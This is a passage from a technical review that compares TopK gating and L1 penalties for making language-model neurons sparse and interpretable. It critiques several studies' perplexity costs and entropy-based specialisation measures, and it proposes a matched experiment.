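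The researchers also used this layer to test whether autoencoders recover known units. They trained a TopK autoencoder on the layer's outputs, with 8,192 latents and k = 8 to match the layer. On average, a neuron's value vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the closest decoder vector. A transcoder, which predicts the outputs from the layer's inputs, reached 0.709. The transcoder also did better than the autoencoder with K = 4 or 16 and with BatchTopK. An autoencoder can thus miss much of a sparse layer's structure even with the right width and k. This supports building the limit into the model when the drawbacks are acceptable.

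### What a gate on the hidden state costs

All of these results come from tiny models trained on simple stories. Takahashi and colleagues trained models of up to about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. They applied their gate to the hidden state (k = 64) in all but the last two layers.

They conclude that the gate "does not materially degrade language-model performance". These are their results for the 24-layer models of width 2,048:

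| Measure | Dense | Gated | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, held-out web pages | 9.33 | 11.63 | |
| Perplexity, WikiText | 11.73 | 21.98 | |
| ARC-Easy (%) | 64.06 | 32.62 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge (%) | 29.52 | 21.42 | 25 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 37.49 | 27.90 | 25 |
| OpenBookQA (%) | 25.40 | 27.80 | 25 |
| WinoGrande (%) | 53.20 | 52.33 | 50 |
| LAMBADA (%) | 38.81 | 35.11 | near 0 |

The table doesn't support that conclusion. The gated model scored about as well as the dense model on OpenBookQA and WinoGrande, but the dense model was hardly better than guessing on those tests. On ARC-Easy, which has school science questions, the dense model beat guessing by 39 points and the gated model by 8. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the margin over guessing fell from 12 points to 3. Perplexity rose by 25% on text like the training data and by 87% on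 WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

A dense model of the same width with only 8 layers had a perplexity of 11.22 on the held-out web pages, slightly better than the 24-layer gated model. The gate therefore raised perplexity about as much as removing two-thirds of the layers. It lowered the score on the science questions in ARC-Easy considerably more than removing those layers did, as the 8-layer dense model still scored 58.08.

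Some of the accuracy figures that Takahashi and colleagues report must be copying errors. In a separate table comparing values of k, the models with k = 8 and k = 64 have identical scores on all six tests, as do the model with k = 128 and the dense model, although the perplexities differ. The main table could contain other errors.

Takahashi and colleagues got better results for gating in their follow-up of March 2026, which was not peer reviewed. They compared gated models of width 3,072 with dense ones of width 1,024. At 24 layers, the gated model had the lower perplexity, 9.45 against 11.76. (The paper prints the logarithms, 2.246 and 2.465, under the heading "perplexity".) The gated model nearly matched the dense one on HellaSwag (36.66% against 37.39%) but was still 10 points behind on ARC-Easy (47.05% against 57.37%). So extra width can more than make up for the loss in average prediction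 without restoring every ability. However, the gated model's perplexity was slightly higher than that of the dense model of width 2,048 in the first study.

### How the cost depends on k

In 8-layer models of width 1,024, Takahashi and colleagues also varied k:

| Entries kept (k) | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 8 | 18.75 |
| 16 | 17.32 |
| 32 | 16.55 |
| 64 | 16.13 |
| 128 | 15.91 |
| 256 | 15.89 |
| 512 | 15.81 |
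| No gate | 14.67 |

Keeping half of the entries (k = 512) raised perplexity by 1.14, and cutting k to 64 raised it by another 0.32. Most of the total increase therefore came from gating the hidden state at all, rather than from how few entries the gate kept. This may be specific to the hidden state, which carries forward what earlier layers have computed. Whatever the gate removes is missing from the input to every later layer, whereas a gate inside an MLP restricts only what that layer adds.

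Below k = 64, tightening the limit affects the loss more. Fitting these losses with the kind of power law that Korznikov and colleagues used gives an exponent for k of about 0.004 between 512 and 64 and about 0.025 between 64 and 8, so no single exponent fits both ranges. This doesn't refute the width–sparsity law for MLP neurons, because the gates act on different parts of the network, but it is a good reason not to extend that law beyond the values of K used to fit it.

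Gating the last layers raised perplexity the most. With all eight layers gated, perplexity was 19.40. Leaving the final layer ungated lowered it to 17.06, and leaving the last two ungated lowered it to 16.13. The units in those two layers showed no sign of the specialisation the researchers found elsewhere, so the model remains hard to interpret just before it makes its prediction.

### Do entropy measures show specialisation?

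Takahashi and colleagues measured specialisation with two kinds of entropy. Token entropy describes how evenly a unit's activation is spread over the vocabulary. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the unit's total activation that fall on each token, then

token entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

A unit that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to m tokens has an entropy of log m. In the dense 24-layer models, the average entropy was 9.3 to 9.5 in the early layers and 8 to 9 near the output. It was 6 to 7 throughout the gated layers, and lower in the wider model.

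Semantic entropy is meant to measure whether the tokens that strongly activate a unit are related in meaning. It is the entropy of the similarities between the embedding vectors of every pair of tokens whose average activation exceeds a threshold, sorted into 1,000 bins, with pairs of common tokens counting for more. The dense models averaged 4.3 to 4.4 and the gated layers 3.0 to 3.7.

Part of the fall in token entropy would occur even if training had changed nothing. Suppose a unit's average activations on eight equally common and unrelated tokens are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Its entropy is 2.8 bits, the same as for a unit that responds equally to about seven tokens. If a gate lets the unit fire only on the two tokens that activate it most, its entropy falls to 1.0 bit, even though its weights haven't changed and the two tokens could be as unrelated as "recipe" and "tax".

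With k = 64, the average unit fires on at most a sixteenth of inputs at width 1,024 and a thirty-second at width 2,048. If firing depended only on the current token, and all tokens were equally common, the average unit could respond to at most that share of the vocabulary. The highest possible entropy would then fall by log 16 at the smaller width, which is 4 in base 2 or 2.8 in natural logarithms. The observed gap in the early layers is about 2.3 to 3.5, so the lower firing rate could explain most or all of it. Doubling the width would lower the maximum by another log 2, which could explain why the wider model had lower entropy.

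A unit can fire less often without having lower token entropy. One that fired on one in sixteen occurrences of every token would have the same entropy as one that fired at the same strength on every occurrence. The low values therefore show that the gated units are selective about tokens, but not how much of that selectivity came from training and how much from cutting off weak responses.

Both entropies rise sharply in the final two layers, where the gate ends, which suggests that the cutoff matters a great deal. Takahashi and colleagues interpret the rise as the model reintegrating information and making it more abstract. A simpler explanation is that an ungated layer adds a small amount to nearly every entry of a sparse hidden state, so units that were silent on most tokens become slightly active on all of them. The study lacks a control that applies the k = 64 gate to the dense model's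 hidden states only during measurement, which would show how far that model's entropy falls without any sparse training.

The training curves show some evidence of learning. The lower end of the range of both entropies kept falling in the gated layers. The gate was still closing during the first 4,000 of the 20,000 steps, so only a fall after then must come from changes in the weights.

Another problem with semantic entropy is that it measures how varied the similarities are, not how high they are. A unit that passed the threshold only on "recipe" and "tax" would have at most two distinct similarities, one between each word and itself and one between the two words. Its entropy couldn't exceed 1 bit, well below the average for the gated layers, even though the words are unrelated. A gate that leaves each unit with fewer strongly activating tokens can therefore lower semantic entropy without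 making those tokens any closer in meaning.

The dense figures are also uncertain because hidden states in an ordinary transformer contain negative values, which can make token entropy undefined. The formula divides each average activation by the sum of the averages to get a share, then takes the logarithm of each share. Averages of 3, −2 and 1 would give shares of 1.5, −1 and 0.5, and −1 has no real logarithm. Takahashi and colleagues don't explain how they handled negative values, so their choice could account for part of the gap between dense and gated models.

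### Steering with single units

Interventions avoid the problems with entropy because they test how a unit affects the output. Takahashi and colleagues picked units with low semantic entropy, labelled them by hand according to the tokens that activated them most, and added a constant of between 5 and 30 to one unit at every position. The prompt was "Once upon a time". Without intervention, the model began a story about two brothers. Raising the "history" unit led to a passage about what the Romans and Greeks called other people, and raising the "science" unit led to one about scientists. Raising the "number" unit produced little except number words, and raising the "work" unit produced a repetitive passage about a power plant and its engine.

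Steering changes the text, mostly in ways that match the labels. But these are four selected examples on one prompt, and two of them are barely coherent. The study has no equivalent test on a dense model. Adding a large constant to one entry of a dense hidden state would also change the text, so the examples don't show that the gate made steering easier or more precise.

The gated models have a clearer advantage for studying how units develop. The "work" unit is entry 894 of the hidden state, and the same entry exists in every layer and at every stage of training. During roughly the first 1,000 steps, it responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers, and later in nearly all layers. Researchers who train a separate autoencoder for each stage first have to match the latents across stages.

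### Training with the gate and running without it

The self-ablating transformers of Ferrao and colleagues use their gate only during training. If the finished model's neurons are more specialised than those of an ordinary model, training must have changed the weights, because the gate is no longer there to hide weak activations during measurement.

They found signs of such a change in small models that they also trained on TinyStories. An automatic search for the connections responsible for a behaviour returned as few as 30, substantially fewer than the 79 in the ordinary model. A score for how closely written explanations fit the neurons rose only slightly, from 0.41 to at most 0.46.

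The gains didn't grow steadily as k fell. If neurons specialise because they compete for a limited number of active slots, a stricter limit should have a stronger effect, at least until the model has too few active units. Neuron entropy also rose in three of the eight layers and fell in others. The changes may come from training with the gate in general, which disturbs the network in several ways, rather than specifically from having few active units.

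The models lost some predictive ability even though they ran without the gate. Perplexity rose from 5.73 to as much as 6.97, a 21.6% increase, which is slightly more than the 20% maximum that Ferrao and colleagues give. They present this loss as a drawback of training and say the model needs no extra computation when in use.

Ferrao and colleagues' most surprising claim is in their paper's subtitle, "More Interpretability, Less Sparsity". They base it on an L1 norm that was higher in the self-ablating models, which they describe once as a norm of the activations and elsewhere as a norm of the weights. If it covers activations, it would rise when the same neurons fired more strongly, even if the number of active neurons stayed the same. If it covers weights, it doesn't measure activity. They may be right that neurons can specialise without becoming less active, but to show it they would need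 to count the neurons active on each input, for example those above a fixed share of the layer's largest activation.

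## Is an L1 penalty too costly for language models?

The TopK studies in the previous section had no L1 models for comparison. *Training for Interpretability*, an essay that one person published without peer review, appears to report the only experiment that tried both constraints on the neurons of a language model. The author concluded that L1 worsens prediction too much for what it achieves and that there is no reason to prefer it to TopK. Two studies of much larger models seem to contradict this. Both used L1 to reduce the computation needed to run the models, and made most neurons inactive with little effect on prediction.

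### The direct comparison

The author trained six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters on TinyStories, the same kind of children's stories that Korznikov and colleagues used. Each setting was run once, for 50,000 steps. The essay doesn't give the width of the MLP layers, but the model's 10.6 million non-embedding parameters are consistent with a width of 1,536 neurons.

| Model | Neurons active per input | Perplexity | Change in polysemanticity score |
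|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | about 85% | 19.8 | |
| L1, λ = 0.001 | about 60% | about 22.8 | −5% |
| TopK, k = 10% | 10% | 20.5 | −30% |

TopK did better on every measure in the table. However, about 35% of its neurons never fired on the validation data, and it isn't clear how the author counted these dead neurons in the polysemanticity score, which measures how evenly a neuron's activity spreads over categories of context. If the author gave them zero entropy, they would lower the average score by roughly 35%, which is more than the whole improvement, even if the other neurons were as polysemantic as before. If the author left them out of the average, they don't affect it. A gate can also lower entropy by hiding weak responses, as it may have done in the models of Takahashi and colleagues.

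The author also inspected 20 random neurons from each model by hand, using the ten examples that activated each one most strongly. In the TopK model, nine neurons (45%) were clearly monosemantic, compared with five (25%) in the unconstrained model. With samples this small, a difference at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the two models had the same share of monosemantic neurons. The essay gives no rating for the L1 model, so the hand inspection can't help to choose between L1 and TopK.

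The author also trained sparse autoencoders on the finished models. Those trained on the TopK model used fewer active latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The author suspects that features in the TopK model remain entangled even though its activations are sparse. A simpler explanation is that autoencoders generally reconstruct less accurately when they use fewer active latents, so the two results may reflect the same trade-off. The error may also have been larger because the activations were larger, unless the author rescaled them. Comparing the autoencoders at the same L0, and dividing each error by the variance of the activations, would help to distinguish these explanations.

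### Why the comparison doesn't settle the matter

The L1 model had six times as many active neurons as the TopK model. This matters less for the capability result, since L1 raised perplexity more while silencing fewer neurons, and a larger λ would presumably have raised perplexity further. But it matters a great deal for the interpretability result. If neurons specialise because they have few chances to be active, a layer where 60% of them fire on each input should show little specialisation. The 5% improvement is therefore weak evidence of what L1 would do with 10% active.

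The author tried only two values of λ, 0.001 and 0.01, and reports figures only for 0.001. The essay also doesn't name the model's activation function, which largely determines whether an L1 penalty can produce zeros.

The unconstrained model is a weak baseline too. Its perplexity of 19.8 is high for TinyStories. The ordinary model of Ferrao and colleagues reached 5.73, and the loss of 1.466 that Korznikov and colleagues measured for their main gated model corresponds to a perplexity of about 4.3. Different tokenization could account for some of the gap, but one this large suggests that training was far from complete. In that case, the essay's results may partly reflect how quickly each model learned.

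### L1 in larger models

In Cetin and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter ReLU model, an L1 penalty reduced the number of active neurons per layer from 911 to 29, out of 5,632. The researchers compared penalised and unpenalised models at four sizes on seven multiple-choice tests of reasoning and common sense, setting λ to their recommended 2 × 10⁻⁵.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Average score without L1 | Average score with L1 |
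|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 10 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% |

These averages are not very sensitive to differences between models. On CommonsenseQA, where each question has five possible answers, every model scored between 18.6% and 22.3%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The L1 penalty also raised some individual scores and lowered others. On easy science questions, it lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score by 3.6 points and raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's by 1.8.

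Cross-entropy is a better guide, and it worsened from 2.255 to 2.297 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. That amounts to a 4.3% rise in perplexity, although Cetin and colleagues describe cross-entropy increases of up to 2% as negligible. At a λ of 3 × 10⁻⁵, average task performance fell from 46.4% to 44.8%, but they write that this setting caused essentially no drop. The penalty therefore seems to start noticeably reducing performance just above the recommended value.

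At the recommended λ, more than 30% of neurons were dead. Cetin and colleagues tried to revive them by blending a little random noise into the neurons' weights after every training step. This almost eliminated dead neurons and left the average number of active neurons at 29, but cross-entropy hardly changed (2.298). The average test score rose slightly, to 46.6%. Dead neurons therefore don't seem to explain much of the performance loss from L1 at this setting.

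The remedy could be a problem for interpretability, though. Cetin and colleagues count a neuron as dead if it doesn't activate during one training step, or about a million tokens. If the remedy uses the same test, it would also overwrite a working neuron whose feature appears less than once in a million tokens.

Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, started from models already trained with SiLU. They replaced SiLU with a function that is the same for positive inputs but zero for negative ones, then continued training with an L1 penalty. To reach 90% sparsity, they adjusted λ automatically, multiplying it by 1.03 after each step with too few zero activations and dividing it by 1.03 after each step with too many. This removes much of the trial and error in choosing λ. Because the rule counts actual zeros, it also prevents a drop in L1 caused by the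 rescaling loophole from being mistaken for sparsity.

Their main results are for a model with 810 million non-embedding parameters. All three versions had the same amount of further training.

| Further training | Loss | Activations equal to zero |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU, no penalty | 2.145 | |
| New function, no penalty | 2.153 | 69% |
| New function, L1 with a 90% target | 2.160 | 89% |

About half of the increase in loss came from changing the activation function and half from the penalty. The penalty cut the active share from 31% to 11% and raised the loss by 0.007. That increase is small but probably not just noise, because four runs of a comparable unconstrained model had a standard deviation of 0.002. The average score on 12 tests fell from 39.6 to 39.2.

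The method reduced performance more when Lomeli and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-1.7B, a published model that had been trained on far more data. Compared with further training alone, it lowered the average score on the same tests by 1.6 points, from 49.4. Scores on the two code-writing tests fell the most, by 4.3 and 3.8 points. The score on MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects, fell by 3.0 points. Particular abilities can therefore decline more than a small increase in average loss would suggest.

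Lomeli and colleagues compare their 90% sparsity with the "critical sparsity" in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, the highest sparsity at which a model keeps 99% of its performance. Without further training, this was at most 40% for a model with eight billion parameters. The comparison suggests that training greatly increases how much sparsity a model can tolerate, but the two figures use different criteria. Lomeli and colleagues allow a 1% increase in loss rather than a 1% drop in performance, and their sparse Qwen3 model kept only about 97% of its average test score.

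The studies report costs in different units, which makes the conflict look larger than it is. Converting them all to perplexity gives:

| Model | Constraint | Neurons active, before and after | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training for Interpretability*, 30 million | L1 | 85% → 60% | 15% |
| *Training for Interpretability*, 30 million | TopK | 85% → 10% | 3.5% |
| Cetin and colleagues, 1.5 billion | L1 | 16% → 0.5% | 4.3% |
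| Lomeli and colleagues, 0.81 billion | L1 | nearly 100% → 11% | 1.5% |
| Lomeli and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | L1 | nearly 100% → 10% | 2.6% |
| Lomeli and colleagues, eight experts | L1 | nearly 100% → 11% | 8.7% |

The figures from Lomeli and colleagues include the effect of replacing SiLU. Including it would bring the figure from Cetin and colleagues to 5.9%. The last row is for a mixture-of-experts model, in which only two of eight blocks of neurons run on each token. Silencing its neurons harmed performance more, perhaps because running only two blocks already left out much of what each token didn't need.

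In most of these larger models, L1 reduced performance about as much as TopK did in the essay, and in the model of Cetin and colleagues it left a far smaller share of neurons active. The width–sparsity law that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to their TopK models predicts a 5% rise in loss when the number of active neurons falls from 911 to 29, whereas the L1 penalty raised it by 1.9%. Because that law comes from tiny models, this isn't good evidence that L1 harms performance less than TopK, but it gives no sign that L1 is much worse.

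Neither of the larger studies measured interpretability. Cetin and colleagues counted how many neurons fired on different tokens but didn't examine what any neuron responded to. Lomeli and colleagues measured loss, test scores and speed. The results of both studies undermine the claim that an L1 penalty is impractical for language models, but they don't show whether it makes neurons specialise.

### Explaining the conflict

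The activation function is the most likely explanation. The essay describes its model as "GPT-2-style", and GPT-2 uses GELU, which almost never outputs exactly zero. The unconstrained model's high activity also suggests GELU. A ReLU neuron with random weights outputs zero on about half of its inputs, and training usually increases that share. *BitSparse* (2026) describes a 162-million-parameter model in which the share of zeros rose quickly from about 50% to 82%. That model used squared ReLU, which outputs zero on the same inputs as ReLU. In a finished eight-billion-parameter model with squared ReLU, the share was 93%. An average of 85% active would be very unusual for either function, but it is easier to explain if the author used GELU and counted any neuron above a small cutoff as active.

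Lomeli and colleagues tested an L1 penalty while keeping SiLU, which resembles GELU. The penalty produced little sparsity, and at a given λ it raised the loss more than it did after the switch from SiLU. This matches the essay's description of its L1 model, whose activations became weaker without its neurons becoming much more selective. A TopK gate creates zeros with any activation function, so if the essay's model used GELU, the comparison was unfair to L1.

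The strength of the penalty could also have differed. The essay doesn't specify whether its penalty sums or averages the activations. If it sums them, each unit of activation adds 0.001 to the loss on a token. If it averages over all 9,216 neurons in the six layers, each unit adds about 10⁻⁷. In the 810-million-parameter model, Lomeli and colleagues tried fixed penalties equivalent to between 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 6 × 10⁻⁶ per unit. Over that range, the share of zeros rose from 74% to 89%, while the loss rose only from 2.160 to 2.166.

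Neither reading of the essay fits a ReLU network well. A penalty of 0.001 per unit is about 170 times stronger than any that Lomeli and colleagues tried here, so it should have left far fewer than 60% of the neurons active. A penalty of 10⁻⁷ should have barely harmed prediction. A strong penalty on GELU neurons would fit the essay, because it could weaken every activation and damage prediction without producing many zeros. This argument is rough, since the same penalty can affect different models differently.

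The penalty in Cetin and colleagues' work is also uncertain. Their printed formula implies a penalty of about 10⁻¹⁰ per unit, over a hundred times weaker than the weakest Lomeli and colleagues tried, yet it had a large effect. One of their code listings divides the total by the number of tokens but not by the number of neurons. If they trained this way and still averaged over the 28 layers, the penalty was about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per unit, which is much more plausible. Anyone who copies the coefficient without checking how the total was divided could be wrong by a factor of several thousand.

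Model size probably matters less. Lomeli and colleagues found larger models easier to sparsify. From 70 million to 1.84 billion parameters, the share of zeros rose by 6 percentage points without a penalty and by 10 at a λ of 0.03. Cetin and colleagues saw a similar trend between 0.5 and 2 billion parameters. In both studies, the formula divides the penalty by a number that grows with the model, so if the code follows it, the larger models became sparser even though the penalty on each neuron was weaker.

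But the larger models also trained on proportionally more text. Lomeli and colleagues cite earlier work in which the sparsity of ReLU models depended on the amount of training data and hardly at all on model size. Neither study separates the effects of size and training data, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from longer training.

More importantly, L1 also barely raised the loss in small models. In the 70-million-parameter model of Lomeli and colleagues, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.03 increased the share of zeros from 65% to 81%, while the loss rose by only 0.003, which is within the variation they saw between seeds at this size. The essay's model has about a seventh as many non-embedding parameters, and it would be surprising if that alone made the penalty increase the loss so much more.

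Timing doesn't explain the conflict well. Lomeli and colleagues added the penalty only after their models had learned a good deal, which might have limited the harm to prediction. But Cetin and colleagues applied theirs from the first step, and sparsity settled within about a thousand steps. Lomeli and colleagues also tried penalising the activations during the original training, but at most values of λ this left the final model slightly less sparse, with little or no benefit to its loss. The model still used SiLU during that stage, so this result could be due to the early penalty, to penalising the wrong kind of neuron, or to both.

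### Matched comparisons of expert routing

Researchers have compared L1 with TopK at similar sparsity for a related problem, routing in mixture-of-experts models. A router is a small component that scores each block of neurons, or expert, and selects which ones to run. Routers usually keep the K experts with the highest scores. In *ReMoE*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024) instead passed the scores through a ReLU and used an L1 penalty to make most of them zero. They adjusted λ during training so that the average number of active experts matched K, a rule that Lomeli and colleagues later adopted for neurons.

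With eight experts and one active on average, the L1 model scored higher than the TopK model, with a mean of 40.0% on seven tests compared with 39.7%. The L1 models also had a lower validation loss in every configuration Wang, Zhu and Chen tried, from 4 to 128 experts. Many experts are active during the first hundred or so steps of L1 training, so the researchers gave the TopK models extra training to make the total computation equal. They also report that experts specialised more by subject with L1.

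Lomeli and colleagues got the opposite result. Their TopK router left 75% of the experts inactive and had a loss of 2.007. With L1 and an automatically adjusted λ, 70% or 71% were inactive and the loss was 2.023 or 2.027. TopK therefore predicted better with fewer active experts. One difference is that Wang, Zhu and Chen used ReLU in the router throughout, whereas Lomeli and colleagues began with SiLU and switched later. Wang, Zhu and Chen also penalised the busiest experts more heavily, which spreads the work more evenly.

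Even if these results agreed, they might not apply to single neurons. A router with one active expert replaces the layer's whole output when it switches experts, whereas a TopK gate with 154 active neurons changes only a small part of the output when it swaps one neuron for another. The abrupt switching that L1 avoids should therefore do less harm in a layer of neurons, which would reduce L1's advantage.

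### The missing experiment

A fair test would be to train the same ReLU transformer with each constraint, at the same width and on the same data in the same order. The researcher would choose K for the TopK models and adjust λ automatically until the L1 models had the same average L0. L1 lets activity vary between layers, so matching L0 separately in each layer would be best. A third group of models could use BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active neurons across many inputs. If BatchTopK and L1 gave similar results and TopK did not, the difference would probably come from TopK's fixed count for each input rather than its ranking of neurons.

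Models with the same sparsity and width may still differ in loss, because one constraint may harm prediction more than the other. The experiment therefore needs to compare loss and interpretability at the same width and L0. It then needs to widen the layers of whichever model predicts worse until the losses are equal, and compare interpretability again. Korznikov and colleagues chose their dense comparison models in a similar way.

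An interpretability comparison should treat dead neurons the same way in every model and include the number of dead neurons in each. Rescoring every model with the same activation cutoff would also help keep either constraint from scoring better merely because it hides weak activations. Switching neurons off and measuring the change in predictions would test whether the neurons' descriptions match their effects.

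Several seeds are necessary, though probably more for interpretability than for loss. In Lomeli and colleagues' unconstrained models, the loss varied between seeds by only 0.002 to 0.005. AutoInterp scores are much noisier. Korznikov and colleagues scored 100 neurons per model and got 95% intervals of about ±0.05, so two models would have to differ by roughly 0.07 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Scoring 400 neurons per model would halve that threshold. Variation between training runs would add to the noise, but nobody has measured it for these scores.

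None of this requires a large model. Testing two methods at three values of L0, with five seeds each, would take 30 training runs, fewer than the 35 models Korznikov and colleagues trained for their study of TopK. A first experiment could use even less compute by running AutoInterp on two existing models of the kind Cetin and colleagues trained, one with the L1 penalty and one without. It would show whether neurons become easier to describe when L1 leaves only 29 of 5,632 active, though it wouldn't compare L1 with TopK.
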